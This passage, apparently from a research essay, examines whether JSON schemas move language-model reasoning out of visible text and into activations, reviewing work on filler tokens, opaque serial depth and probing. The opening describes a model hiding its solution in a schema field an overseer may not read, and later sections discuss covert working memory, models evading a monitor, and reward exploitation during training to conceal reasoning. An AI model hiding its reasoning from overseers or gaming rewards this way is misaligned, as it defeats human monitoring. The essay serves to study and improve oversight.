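The object is valid, and the visible output contains the whole solution. An overseer who sees only the "answer" field will miss the solution unless they also read the raw text. A developer could restrict "unit" to a list of allowed words, but this might also remove the only place where the model could work through the problem. Ray offers this as a possible mechanism and did not measure how often models use fields this way.

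Text that means one thing to a reader but serves a different function for the model is harder to detect. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens, which help the model produce its answer, from reasoning text, which is what a person understands when reading those tokens as English. Outcome-only training rewards useful tokens whether or not the English describes how the model uses them. A "verification" field could therefore look like a check while the model uses it as working memory for something else.

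### The argument from stable accuracy

The claim that the work has moved into the activations usually rests on an argument like this:

1. In free form, the model writes out its steps and gets the right answer.
2. Under a schema, it leaves out some or all of those steps.
3. Its accuracy stays the same.
4. It must therefore have done the missing steps internally.

If a model answers without writing steps anywhere, it must have produced the answer internally, but this doesn't show that the schema moved the missing steps inside the model. The model could have taken a shorter route or remembered a similar problem. It may also have been able to answer without the steps all along, in which case the schema removed only an explanation.

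Some evidence suggests that written steps can be redundant in this way. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews studies in which a model's activations indicated whether an answer would be right before the text reached it, so researchers could stop the reasoning early with little or no loss. But some of the studies it reviews compared methods that used different amounts of computation.

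If a model's accuracy falls when it answers without written steps, the simplest explanation is that it failed to do the missing work internally. Suppose it solves F problems with written steps and S of the same problems without them. Hidden work can then account for at most S correct answers, and the model lost at least F − S solutions. Some of the S answers may be lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions.

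### Applying the test

The largest losses described earlier seem to come from lost computation. GPT-4o mini solved only 10 of 100 problems through a forced function call, so hidden computation could explain at most those 10 correct answers. The steep losses with answer-only schemas, for GPT-4o and for Ray's small models on arithmetic, fit the same explanation. In each case the format applied to the visible output, and the models did no separate thinking.

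GPT-4o mini's results in JSON mode are more ambiguous. According to *Capacity, Not Format*, its median response shrank from 752 tokens to 436, and its accuracy fell by nine points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The model may have done some steps internally, or it may have repeated itself less. Token count is a poor guide to the number of steps, since the same model's answers with the full schema were longer than its plain-prose answers but much less accurate.

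Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy didn't drop when it answered in JSON, but its prose answers were already very short, so the schema can't be why it left steps unwritten.

Lee and colleagues' paired outputs contain many cases in which reasoning may have moved from the text into the model's activations. About 24% of the answers that were right in free form became wrong when the researchers asked for a format, and about 26% did when they also enforced it. The rest stayed right, even though the structured outputs were usually shorter. Testing whether reasoning had moved would require identifying the steps missing from those shorter outputs and looking for them in the activations.

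In the synthetic arithmetic experiments, which didn't involve a schema, the small model trained to give only answers must have solved the short problems internally, but it couldn't solve most of the long ones.

### What meaningless tokens can do

Models can also do useful computation while producing unrelated text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 frontier models on three synthetic tasks: multiplying large numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Adding meaningless tokens to the visible output before the answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points for some models. The tokens were the same for every question, so they carried no information about any particular question.

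Only some models showed the effect. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either. The paper also reports a 30-point arithmetic gain for Claude Opus 4.6, but the researchers couldn't test that model the same way as most of the others and warn of possible selection effects. The gains were small compared with those from written reasoning.

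A gain also does not prove that the model worked on the problem during the extra tokens. In one test with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when those tokens had no access to the question. They may have helped by changing the model's attention or the position of the answer. Training Qwen on such tokens produced no lasting benefit. Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen to work on one question while writing out its reasoning about another, but it exploited flaws in the rewards instead. This is mild evidence that models will not easily learn to hide one piece of reasoning behind another.

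*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the internal activations of two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had reinforcement learning for written reasoning. On chains of simple equations, meaningless tokens in the visible output raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%. A logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the tokens they most resemble, showed the intermediate values of the calculation at the positions of the meaningless tokens. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it.

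To test whether the model used these hidden values, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the model's stored internal results at those positions from one problem into the other. This changed the answer in 35% of 409 pairs and produced the other problem's answer in 6%. The answer therefore depended on what the model had stored there, although the swap usually damaged the calculation rather than cleanly replacing it.

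JSON's punctuation and field names could provide similar room for computation, but this is only a conjecture. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) reports the closest test, which renamed a reasoning field in the visible output from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%. The new name was both longer and an instruction, so we can't tell from this experiment whether extra tokens alone had any effect. A better test would vary the length of meaningless field names in a schema with no room for written reasoning.

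### How long a calculation can stay unwritten

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down. This opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations between two consecutive readable points, where each operation needs the result of the one before.

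Operations done at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

Each written token counts as a readable point, so the longest unwritten chain in a Transformer is one pass through its layers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the upper bound is

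11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the context. With 131,072 tokens, or 2¹⁷, this comes to 11,322 + 340 = 11,662. Doubling the context adds only 20. But each token that the model writes and reads back allows another pass, so a trace of 1,000 tokens could support a chain up to about 1,000 times as long.

A fixed, meaningless token is the same whatever the model has computed, so reading it back can't return a result to the early layers. It lets the model do more work in parallel but hardly increases the number of steps it can do in sequence. The same is true of a brace or field name that the grammar forces the model to write. Even if the conjecture about JSON is right, punctuation couldn't replace a long series of written steps.

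Experiments also suggest that hard tasks need written steps. Emmons and colleagues (2025), cited by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, tested models on tasks they could do well only with a chain of thought. The models struggled to do these tasks while hiding the relevant behaviour from a monitor.

However, the bound doesn't show which tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning. More than 11,000 operations in a row may be enough to solve many problems that people would work out on paper. The true limit could be lower than the calculated bound, and a model may not have learned to use its full depth.

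*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts JSON and code as readable text, so putting a trace into a schema doesn't change its depth by this measure. It also counts tokens as readable even if ordinary training has garbled the trace. A low depth therefore means that long calculations have to pass through text, but an overseer may not understand that text.

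No open-weight model that reasons in text has an opaque depth above 17,000, by one count, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. It could grow much faster in designs that feed activations back into the model without turning them into words. A model that made 100 such passes before writing anything would have about 100 times the opaque depth of a single pass. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

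For some designs, the depth bound depends almost entirely on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that revises its text over several rounds. The model's depth bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if the intermediate states count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

### Measuring displacement

To test whether a schema moves work into the activations, researchers would need to run the same model on the same problems with and without the schema, then search the model's activations for the steps missing from the trace. In Maya's problem, they would look for the intermediate value, 60. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the schema allows only an answer and thinking is off.

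| Explanation | Free-form run | Run with the schema |
|---|---|---|
| The step moved into the activations | 60 appears just before the model writes it | 60 appears before the answer, though the model never writes it |
| The written step was redundant | 60 and 43 appear before the model writes any steps | 60 and 43 appear before the answer |
| The model no longer did the step | 60 appears just before the model writes it | 60 doesn't appear, and the answer is usually wrong |

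Finding 60 in the activations wouldn't prove that the model used it. Researchers could test this by copying the relevant activations from a version of the problem with six packs, where the intermediate value is 72, into the original run. If the answer changed from 43 to 55, that would be strong evidence that the model used the hidden value. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports similar transplants on 25 tasks, moving activations from a written chain of thought into another run.

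The experiment would also need a run in which the model answers immediately in ordinary text, to separate the effect of the schema from the effect of leaving out the steps. Another run should match the number of tokens, since Baherwani and colleagues showed that extra tokens alone can change accuracy.

A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can give a misleading result if it learns to recognise the task format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B, with thinking off, to identify three types of reasoning. The probes were 100% accurate, but each type came from a different benchmark, so they could have been recognising the benchmark. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed information about the source, number of answer options and response length. This was almost inevitable, because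 removing the source also removed the label the probes had to predict. The result shows that the original 100% was uninformative, but not that the model represents all reasoning alike.

A probe that distinguished JSON runs from prose runs would have the same problem. Researchers should instead look for the value 60 and check that a probe trained on free-form runs can also find it in runs that use the schema.

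A negative result would still be hard to interpret. Brauer and colleagues note that their method can't detect computation in attention patterns or in activations that don't correspond to words. They chose tasks whose intermediate values were numbers or names, and an intention to deceive would be harder to find. The method also needs full access to the activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.
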